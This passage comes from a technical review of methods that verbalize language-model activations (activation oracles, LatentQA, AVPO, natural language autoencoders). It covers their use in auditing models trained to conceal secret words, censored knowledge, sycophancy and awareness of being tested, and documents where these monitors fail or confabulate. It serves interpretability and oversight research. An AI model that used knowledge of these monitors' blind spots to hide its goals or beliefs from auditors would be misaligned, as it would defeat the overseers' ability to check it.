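- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, which made up about 60 percent of the examples

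In all three, the correct answer comes from the text or from a label attached to it. No example records what the target believed. An oracle can therefore do well in training by text inversion, which means inferring the nearby text from the activation and answering from that text.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

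$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction has length 1, so the added vector is always as long as the one it is added to. This lets one oracle accept activations from any layer of the target. It also discards the length of $v_i$, along with any information the target might encode in that length.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one task, they used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each of which gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle's training used activations from the original Gemma but none from these versions. It named the word correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such auditing tasks. On the fourth, which involved instructions hidden in a code,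 prompting the target model to reveal the hidden information worked better.

Another test used facts that the target had learned in training but that were not in its prompt. The researchers trained targets on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. A target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give an attribute. For the open models, oracles were correct about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was correct 35 percent of the time. The oracles thus recovered some of the facts, but the targets themselves gave the right attribute more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly.

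Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. In its summary of the work, Anthropic describes a subtler risk. A target model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without combining them to infer the user's nationality. An oracle could make that inference itself and wrongly attribute it to the target.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the target believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed and compared how strongly the oracle favoured each word. Averaging the two results cancels out any fixed bias towards the last option. It doesn't remove a standing preference for the word "evaluation", which an auditor can detect only by asking the same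 question about other activations.

### The same answers from the text alone

Millicent Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers need the activations at all. They took six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as which currency a country uses. They compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA verbalizer with the same language model reading the original text and the question, without any activations. The table shows average accuracy:

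| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text alone | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had the advantage of several attempts at each question. The software inserted the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the resulting outputs.

The verbalizers, unlike the text-only model, never received the text. To find out whether they could have recovered it, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions using these imperfect reconstructions. Its average accuracy was again 64 percent, the same as for LatentQA. With the activation of only one token, the best reconstructions led to an accuracy of about 31 percent, compared with 38 percent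 for Patchscopes. These results show that a verbalizer could have achieved its scores through text inversion, though they don't prove that verbalizers rely on it. The scores are therefore no evidence that a verbalizer extracts anything else from the activations.

A fairer test uses facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues created three versions of PersonaQA, the set of invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. In the first, each person's attributes fit the stereotype their name suggests. LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time, but a model that was never trained on these people can do fairly well by guessing from the name. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and accuracy on countries fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer's answers about the shuffled people matched the original stereotypes better than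 they matched what the target had learned.

In the third version, both the names and the attributes were invented. Here the researchers also varied which of the two models had learned the facts. These are the averages over six attributes:

| Who had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Only the verbalizer | 37% | 27% |

The zeros are weaker evidence of failure than they seem because, although the target had learned the facts, its activations on a name may not have contained them in a readable form. A linear probe trained on those activations reached only about 25 percent accuracy on questions with at most ten possible answers each.

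The last row shows a clearer failure, because the target knew nothing about these people and a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. Instead, both methods did about as well as when the target knew the facts. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the questions in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers. But even a lucky guess would lead an auditor to credit the target with knowledge it didn't have.

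Activation oracles seem to do somewhat better than the LatentQA verbalizer. They scored 14 percent on a shuffled set similar to the one on which the verbalizer averaged between 3 and 4 percent. The two tests involved different target models and different people, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the broader training.

### Identical words, different activations

In early 2026, Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried activation oracles on a range of safety questions, mostly using the open model Qwen3 32B. A language model judged 77 of the oracle's answers about the target's reasoning and classed 49.4 percent as vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about its calculation" fits so many situations that an auditor can hardly check it.

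The oracle's specific answers were often confabulations. The researchers had the target solve arithmetic problems without writing out its working, and asked the oracle to predict the result. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the true result was 138 or −8,369.

Another experiment aimed to rule out text inversion. The target received some problems in full and others with a necessary fact missing, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in its reasoning in either case. The words were identical, but the activations differed because the problems did. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing for both versions of the problem. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when nothing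 was missing.

The result has a second possible explanation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of problem as one in which the target lacks a fact without recognising the gap. If that happened here, the target's activations might not have contained the answer. The oracle's false alarms are failures under either explanation.

Jakkli and colleagues also tried to extract censored knowledge. Qwen models contain information about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, but they either refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The oracle revealed the censored information, but it often revealed more when it received no activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen given the transcript did about as well. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and its training on questions and answers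 had apparently weakened the censorship. An auditor who saw only the oracle's answers could easily have concluded that they came from the target's hidden knowledge. The comparison covered only three prompts.

On some tasks, though, the oracles did extract information beyond the text. When the researchers steered the target slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a language model could detect it in the target's text. The oracle was also better at recovering the tokens that came before a short passage, with an F1 of 45 percent compared with 19.5 percent for a model that saw only the passage. The oracle was therefore reading the activations, but recovering earlier tokens is also exactly what text inversion requires.

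The hardest task was explaining why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 cases while keeping the final words the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it was repeating a keyword from just before those final words. With four explanations to choose from, the oracle was right on 66 percent of questions and a text-only model on 47 percent, but there were only 15 questions.

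Part of the oracles' poor record comes from how researchers score them. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, this gave an accuracy of 50 percent, no better than chance. But when the oracle's answers on one sycophantic case and one other were compared, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore compare an oracle's probabilities across many cases, including some with known answers, instead of trusting a single "No".

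### Should the verbalizer be a copy of the target?

A verbalizer that is a copy of the target shares its knowledge, so the auditor can't tell whose knowledge an answer reflects. A verbalizer from another family would make this easier to check, because the auditor could look for facts that only one of the two models knows. But such a verbalizer performed poorly when Millicent Li and colleagues tested one. They trained Ministral on LatentQA questions using Llama's activations, and it averaged 8 percent accuracy on the six sets of factual questions, compared with 64 percent when Llama read its own activations.

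Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared several models as explainers of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each one to reproduce existing labels for SAE features, then tested it on new features and on whole activations, which were not in its training data. The first column below shows how closely the explainer's labels matched the existing ones, and the second shows the simulation score of its descriptions, multiplied by 100.

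| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74 | 34 |

A much larger model from the same family did worst. Before training the explainer in the last row, the researchers fitted a linear map from the target's activations to the explainer's activations on the same text. This recovered much of the difference, so the larger model did worse partly because its activations represent text differently from the target's. The existing labels have all the faults of labels based on snippets, so a high score in the first column shows only that an explainer has learned to write similar labels.

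The researchers also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments, which gives a firmer standard. In one task, the explainer had to predict how the target's answer would change if researchers replaced one of its activations. Qwen3 8B was exactly right about itself 64 percent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54 percent of the time. In another, the explainer had to predict how the target would answer a multiple-choice question if a hint were removed. Qwen scored 83 percent and Llama 58. The second task doesn't involve activations, so Qwen may have done better simply because it tends to choose the same answers as the target, which is a copy of it.

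Choosing a copy has another cost when the target hides something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3 8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it. They then trained oracles on activations from three sources and tested how often each oracle could name the word. For the versions trained only on this game, and willing to give hints, the results were:

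| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the model under audit was worst at finding what that model was hiding. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" version tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" version did the reverse.

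A linear probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles. Undoing the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23 made the correct word more likely again. The researchers report that the oracles differed only in which model had supplied the training activations, so the failure to name the word need not come from a copied habit of keeping secrets. A plausible explanation is that a trace of the hidden word was present throughout the training activations but never helped answer a training question, so the oracle learned to disregard it.

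The failing oracles often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so an auditor would have had no warning. Every oracle did worse on versions of the target that refused outright to discuss the secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The study covers five words and one model, and it's uncertain whether oracles would learn to miss a more complex secret, such as a concealed goal, in the same way. An auditor can avoid the problem by training the oracle on a version of the model from before the suspect training, but there may be no such version if the target learned to hide something early in its development.

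### Better questions and more activations

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce vagueness and confabulation by changing the training. They suspected that the answers to many LatentQA questions weren't in the activations, which had taught oracles to guess. To write better questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

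They measured progress with AObench, a set of 11 tests scored so that guessing gives zero. The new questions alone raised the average from 0.244 to 0.310. In separate trials, replacing web text with text the target had written added 0.03, and giving the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations helped slightly. All four changes together brought the score to 0.435. A combined score for avoiding confabulation rose from 69 to 85 percent, and one for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, though many answers are still vague.

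More activations also help. The original oracle's explanations of why Qwen3 8B was about to change course scored 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 5 when the oracle received only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The oracle needed about 20 activations to match a copy of Qwen that read the text instead.

Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47 percent of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, the agreed answer was right 94 percent of the time, but only 19 percent of cases remained. This filters out guesses that vary between attempts, but it would help less with the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found, where an oracle can be confidently wrong.

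Even with the improved training, oracles have not been shown to offer more than simpler tools. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. They also briefly trained a model that was given the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would be of little use for monitoring a model whose text is available, but they could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

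### Recovering the text first

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, the auditor can't tell whether the oracle misread the activation or reasoned badly from a correct reading. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. In its method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the source text from the activation of the text's last token, without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, which the auditor can also read.

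Training starts with ordinary reconstruction. The first model then writes eight attempts for each activation, and the researchers score each attempt by

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

Here $G$ measures how well another model can answer a general question from the attempt, $D$ measures the same for a detailed question, and $A$ is the F1 score for matching the source's names and numbers. Further training makes high-scoring attempts more likely than low-scoring ones.

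On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 0.61 out of 1 for answering questions about the source, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for LatentQA. When the smaller Qwen3 4B did the reconstructing, the score was 0.62. A verbalizer from another model family can therefore work well if it has enough training and a trained adapter connects the two models. However, the comparison favours AVPO because the model that judged the final answers had also supplied the rewards for $G$ and $D$.

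A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, with a different judge, gives a more mixed picture:

| | Activation oracle | LatentQA | AVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented name | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Correct sex | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Age within two years | 33% | 39% | 27% |
| Main complaint (score out of 1) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

AVPO almost stopped inventing names, mostly by leaving them out. But its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 percent before the preference training to no better than the 70 percent that a model with no information gets by guessing. The preference training also made the reconstructions repetitive. In the main test, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 1 percent to 28 percent.

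AVPO makes text inversion the goal of the first step instead of a flaw in the evaluation. The auditor can compare the reconstruction with the real text and see what the verbalizer lost or invented. But the training rewards only what was in the source text. In the blackmail test, even a perfect verbalizer would return parts of a transcript that the auditor can already read, and would not show whether the target thought the scenario was a test.

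## Natural language autoencoders and their false claims

The verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives an activation, without a question, and writes text about it. Its main training scores that text by how well another network can rebuild the activation from it, and provides no reference text to imitate. In principle, this rewards the verbalizer for reporting anything the activation contains, including things the transcript doesn't show, but most of the specific claims that researchers have checked were false.

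### From activation to text and back

As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for general readers, the method uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays fixed. The second becomes the verbalizer and the third the reconstructor. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The target reads a text. The software saves the activation of one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and rescales it to length 1.
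2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The software multiplies the activation by a constant and inserts it in place of a special token. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the explanation. A learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original.
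4. The software measures the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

Both networks learn to reduce the average of this distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$. If $h$ and $\text{AR}(z)$ both have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, their squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. An estimate 30 degrees off has an error of 0.27, and one 40 degrees off has an error of 0.47.

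The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't. Its output consists of separate words, so the software can't calculate how a tiny change in the verbalizer's weights would change the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it with reinforcement learning. In their versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with below-average errors more likely. This shifts probability from an explanation that leads to the 40-degree estimate to one that leads to the 30-degree estimate.

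During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from how it wrote at the start, so the starting version acts as a prior. Suppose the penalty has strength $\beta$ and the starting version is 1,000 times as likely to write one explanation as another. If training reaches its optimum, the second explanation becomes more likely than the first only if its reward is higher by more than $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$.

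The loss requires only that the reconstructor can decode the explanation, not that the explanation is true or even in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* attributes the readable output to the penalty and to an initial training stage called the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

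After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. At an FVE of 0.6, the error vector is still about 63 percent as long as the centred activation.

Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method and described it in March 2026. Chalnev first trained the verbalizer on LatentQA questions and on predicting nearby tokens. Given a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, it described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Even so, activations rebuilt from its descriptions identified the correct original among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. The verbalizer also got none of 50 two-digit arithmetic answers right, although a linear probe could read the first digit from the same position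 every time.

### Claude's guesses in the warm start

A language model isn't trained on inputs where one of its own middle-layer activations takes the place of a word, so an unmodified copy of the target produces nonsense when asked to describe one. To fix this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed activations paired with descriptions. Nobody knows the correct descriptions, so they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write substitutes.

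Opus received a text that stopped at a random point and had to list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what came next. The prompt told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer then learned to produce Opus's description from the target's activation at the point where the text stopped, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. Because Opus received only the text and not the activation, its descriptions are guesses about the target.

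Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases into the bottleneck", meaning the text that passes between the two networks. They tried to limit the biases by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, because documents contain no assistant whose thoughts Opus might try to guess. They did not study the biases carefully.

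The warm start probably also teaches the verbalizer to confabulate. One training text describes a purge at the Korean royal court and stops in the middle of the word "Joseon", the name of the dynasty. Opus's description mentions arrests on November 15, 1519, and quotes two section headings. Opus could read these in the text, but the verbalizer had to produce them from the activation of a single token. If that activation doesn't contain the date or the headings, the verbalizer can only learn to invent plausible ones. Bauer and colleagues suspected the same problem with the questions used to train activation oracles.

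The instructions given to Opus also influence which subjects the explanations cover. They suggested genre, style, grammar and expected continuations as possible features, and required the last feature to describe the end of the text. The explanations still follow this pattern after reinforcement learning. An auditor who often sees genre mentioned should not conclude that it dominates the target's processing, because the verbalizer learned to mention genre from Opus's descriptions.

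### One explanation, claim by claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and had the verbalizer describe the activation at the line break that followed. Opus 4.6 then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation makes these claims, among others:

| Claim | True of the text? |
|---|---|
| The text is playful, informal verse | Yes |
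| The last token is a line break | Yes |
| The word before the line break is "rabbit" | No, the line ends with "grab it" |
| The text contains "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | No, but the subject is right |
| The verse has the header "Foolish poetry!" | No |
| Somebody asks for help with a poem's rhymes | No |
| The text contains "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | No, and it is unrelated |
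| The next line will probably mention a rabbit | The text can't settle this |

The last claim is the most useful to an auditor, and it is the only one that cannot be checked against the text. It matches what the target wrote next, and interventions on the target's activations also supported it. But the verbalizer is a capable language model, and it might have guessed the rabbit from the carrot and the need for a rhyme.

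The claim about the word before the line break is false, but it names the word the target was about to use. A false claim about the text can therefore still reflect something in the activation. Without independent evidence, an auditor couldn't tell that the "rabbit" claim did so but the white jacket claim probably didn't.

### Themes, names and details

To measure how often such claims are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the explanations into claims that the documents could confirm or refute, and judged each one. The results depended on how specific the claim was:

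| Kind of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source the text did not mention. Such errors are harder to notice than random ones because they fit what the auditor already knows about the text.

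Claims that recur across nearby tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers ran the verbalizer on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that true claims made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones more often than false claims had. If true claims about named entities were three times as likely to recur as false ones, recurrence would raise the chance that such a claim is true from 28 to 54 percent. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because the explanations come from one verbalizer with the same tendencies each time, and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information.

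Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes and put little weight on single details. They found that deleting true claims usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

These figures cover only claims about the input text. The analysis left out claims such as "the model suspects a test", because no document can confirm what the target suspects. Such claims might be more accurate than claims about names and quotations, since the activation belongs to the target and need not preserve every word of the input. But they might be less accurate, since the warm start trained the verbalizer on another model's guesses about what the target was thinking. Anthropic warns that explanations could be wrong about a model's reasoning just as they are about its input, and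 that these errors would be harder to catch. An auditor can't treat the 64 percent for themes as the chance that a claim about the target's beliefs is true.

### Higher error rates in open models

Anthropic also released verbalizers for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to compare the verbalizers' claims with the source texts. The texts contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims, depending on the target model. The rate was highest for the smallest target, Qwen2.5-7B.

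One source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen verbalizer's explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about somebody's real name, but gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

These explanations were still informative. A language model that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues' standard is also strict for an audit. The source text did not support the claim about the coming rabbit either, but the target did go on to write "rabbit".

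Studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning on three Claude models, while the writing got worse. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their index of both problems correlated with the fraction of variance explained (FVE) at 0.78 to 0.96. The studies used different targets and judges, so it is unclear whether larger models avoid the problem or the results differ because of how they were measured.

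### Starting from false statements

If the verbalizer learns patterns from Claude's guesses, different guesses might produce different explanations. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in mid-2026 by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. Their control, which used ordinary guesses, reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the first experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every guess. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. The sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of the 780 iterations of reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner point out that explanations were limited to 150 tokens. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information, so the verbalizer does better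 using the space for something else.

Next, they told Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions in a way that would be hard to remove. One guess compared the progress of a list to the city's merchant networks. The mentions of Carthage also faded, from 9 percent of explanations after 100 iterations to 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned Carthage, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

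In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify the real features of a text and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly.

Zhang and Turner then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the explanations of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for partly true claims. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word in a different sense.

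| | Ordinary guesses | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the control, even though 99.3 percent of its claims remained false. Reinforcement learning made it slightly more truthful but made the control considerably less so. When a text about exercise stopped partway through the word "exercise", both verbalizers identified the general subject and the last fragment, "exer". The control described rehabilitation marketing, which was partly right, while the other verbalizer incorrectly described a book.

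Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the good reconstruction. One is that a few true elements, especially the last token, are enough. To test this, they trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after only 540 iterations.

The other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tended to write about Portugal whenever a text concerned Latin America, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portugal" as a sign of Latin America. The statement about Portugal would then be informative to the reconstructor even though a human would read it as false. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

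A quick follow-up instead began by training the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens, which it did badly. After reinforcement learning, it invented passages that often had roughly the right subject or tone and ended with the right word. Its FVE was 0.67, the same as a new control's. Several very different writing styles can therefore produce nearly the same reconstruction score.

These results come from one small and fairly old model. Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic used 100,000 to reach an FVE of 0.75. Zhang and Turner's control was also much less truthful than the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, even though that verbalizer had a lower FVE, 0.61. The 7.6 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the verbalizers that Anthropic uses on Claude. The experiments do show that reconstruction training doesn't necessarily correct a verbalizer that starts out making false claims.

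They also suggest which biases are likely to survive. Carthage had nothing to do with the texts, so mentioning it wasted space. A bias that varies with the text could help the reconstructor. For example, if Opus 4.5 tended to describe any neatly formatted problem as part of an "evaluation", the reconstructor could use that word to infer the format, and reinforcement learning would then tend to preserve the bias. An auditor might read the same word as evidence that the target suspected a test. Zhang and Turner did not test a bias of this kind.

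### Information that is not in the text

An NLA's explanation can nevertheless include things that the text doesn't contain. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's four open verbalizers to models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. Each target model had three versions, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers had trained only on the original models.

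The researchers compared explanations at positions where all three versions had processed the same text, which contained none of the secret words. The explanations included the version's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of these positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent. Since the text was identical, text inversion can't explain the difference, so the verbalizers must have used information in the activations.

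A real auditor would not know which word to look for. At most positions the explanation doesn't name the secret, and it may contain several invented names and quotations. Running the original model on the same text would help, because a word that keeps appearing only for the altered model is unlikely to be one the verbalizer tends to produce anyway.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a different kind of hidden information. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations had apparently brought out information that Qwen could not otherwise report. The advantage is specific to models about as capable as Qwen, since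 Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

### Rewarding true claims

Since the loss doesn't require explanations to be true, one remedy is to reward truth separately. Bazzani and Mossing first did this throughout training, using a language model to check the claims. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the explanations became vague. For an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Loyola University Chicago and also mentioned Berkeley. The verbalizer trained with the truth reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting". This is more accurate, but it would give an auditor less to investigate.

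Their second attempt added the reward only for a final 50 iterations, after 500 of ordinary training. Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and with four continuations that the target might have written, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The training then added

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reward, with $\beta$ now setting the weight of the judge's score. Specific, correct claims earned the most, while vague ones earned almost nothing. This made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The verbalizer did become worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the target's activations, but otherwise they found no meaningful loss.

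Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. An explanation usually fits many possible activations. If their average is $\mu(z)$, the lowest error that any reconstructor can achieve on average is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

The error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows this to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but the average is still zero and the error is still 2, so the verbalizer gains nothing from giving this correct information.

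In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, knowing that the answer is east or west settles the matter, so the explanation now earns a reward. The share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support fell on all three targets:

| Target | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
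|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% |

The explanations remained about as useful for identifying properties of the text, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed to the improvement.

Neither remedy checks claims about what the target believes. Flow-NLA rewards any wording that helps to recover the activation. Bazzani and Mossing's judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalise claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. Their training could therefore make an explanation describe the text more accurately without changing how reliable a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is. If an auditor checked a few quotations and found them correct, that would not show that the explanation's claims about the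 model's beliefs were correct too.

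## Why good reconstruction does not show that an explanation is true

An auditor can't check a claim about the target's beliefs against a transcript, so they might reasonably turn to the reconstruction score instead. The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so if it rebuilds an activation much more accurately than it could by guessing the average one, the explanation must contain information about that particular activation. The score also needs no labels, so researchers can compute it even for activations that nobody understands.

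Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this argument. In five tests, another model tried to use the explanations to recover information that the activations probably contained, such as a text's topic or how it continued. On three Claude models, the results improved as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's score for classifying texts rose from 83 to 86 percent.

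But an explanation can contain plenty of information about an activation without being true.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

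The part about the decision might still affect the score, because the reconstructor may have learned that such wording tends to accompany certain activations. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the score would then depend on how the wording changes the reconstruction, whether or not the target was deciding anything. The claim about the decision is usually the one that matters to an auditor.

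### The lowest possible error

Lek and colleagues express part of the problem mathematically. Let $H$ be an activation, $z$ an explanation and $u$ the reconstructor's estimate, where $H$ and $u$ both have length 1. The average squared error for a given explanation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$$

Here $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$, weighted by how often each one leads to $z$. The best estimate points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which gives the minimum of $2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$ mentioned earlier.

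The meaning of the words in $z$ appears nowhere in this formula. All that counts is when the verbalizer writes them. Suppose again that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west:

| Text | The verbalizer writes it when the activation points | Length of the mean | Lowest possible error |
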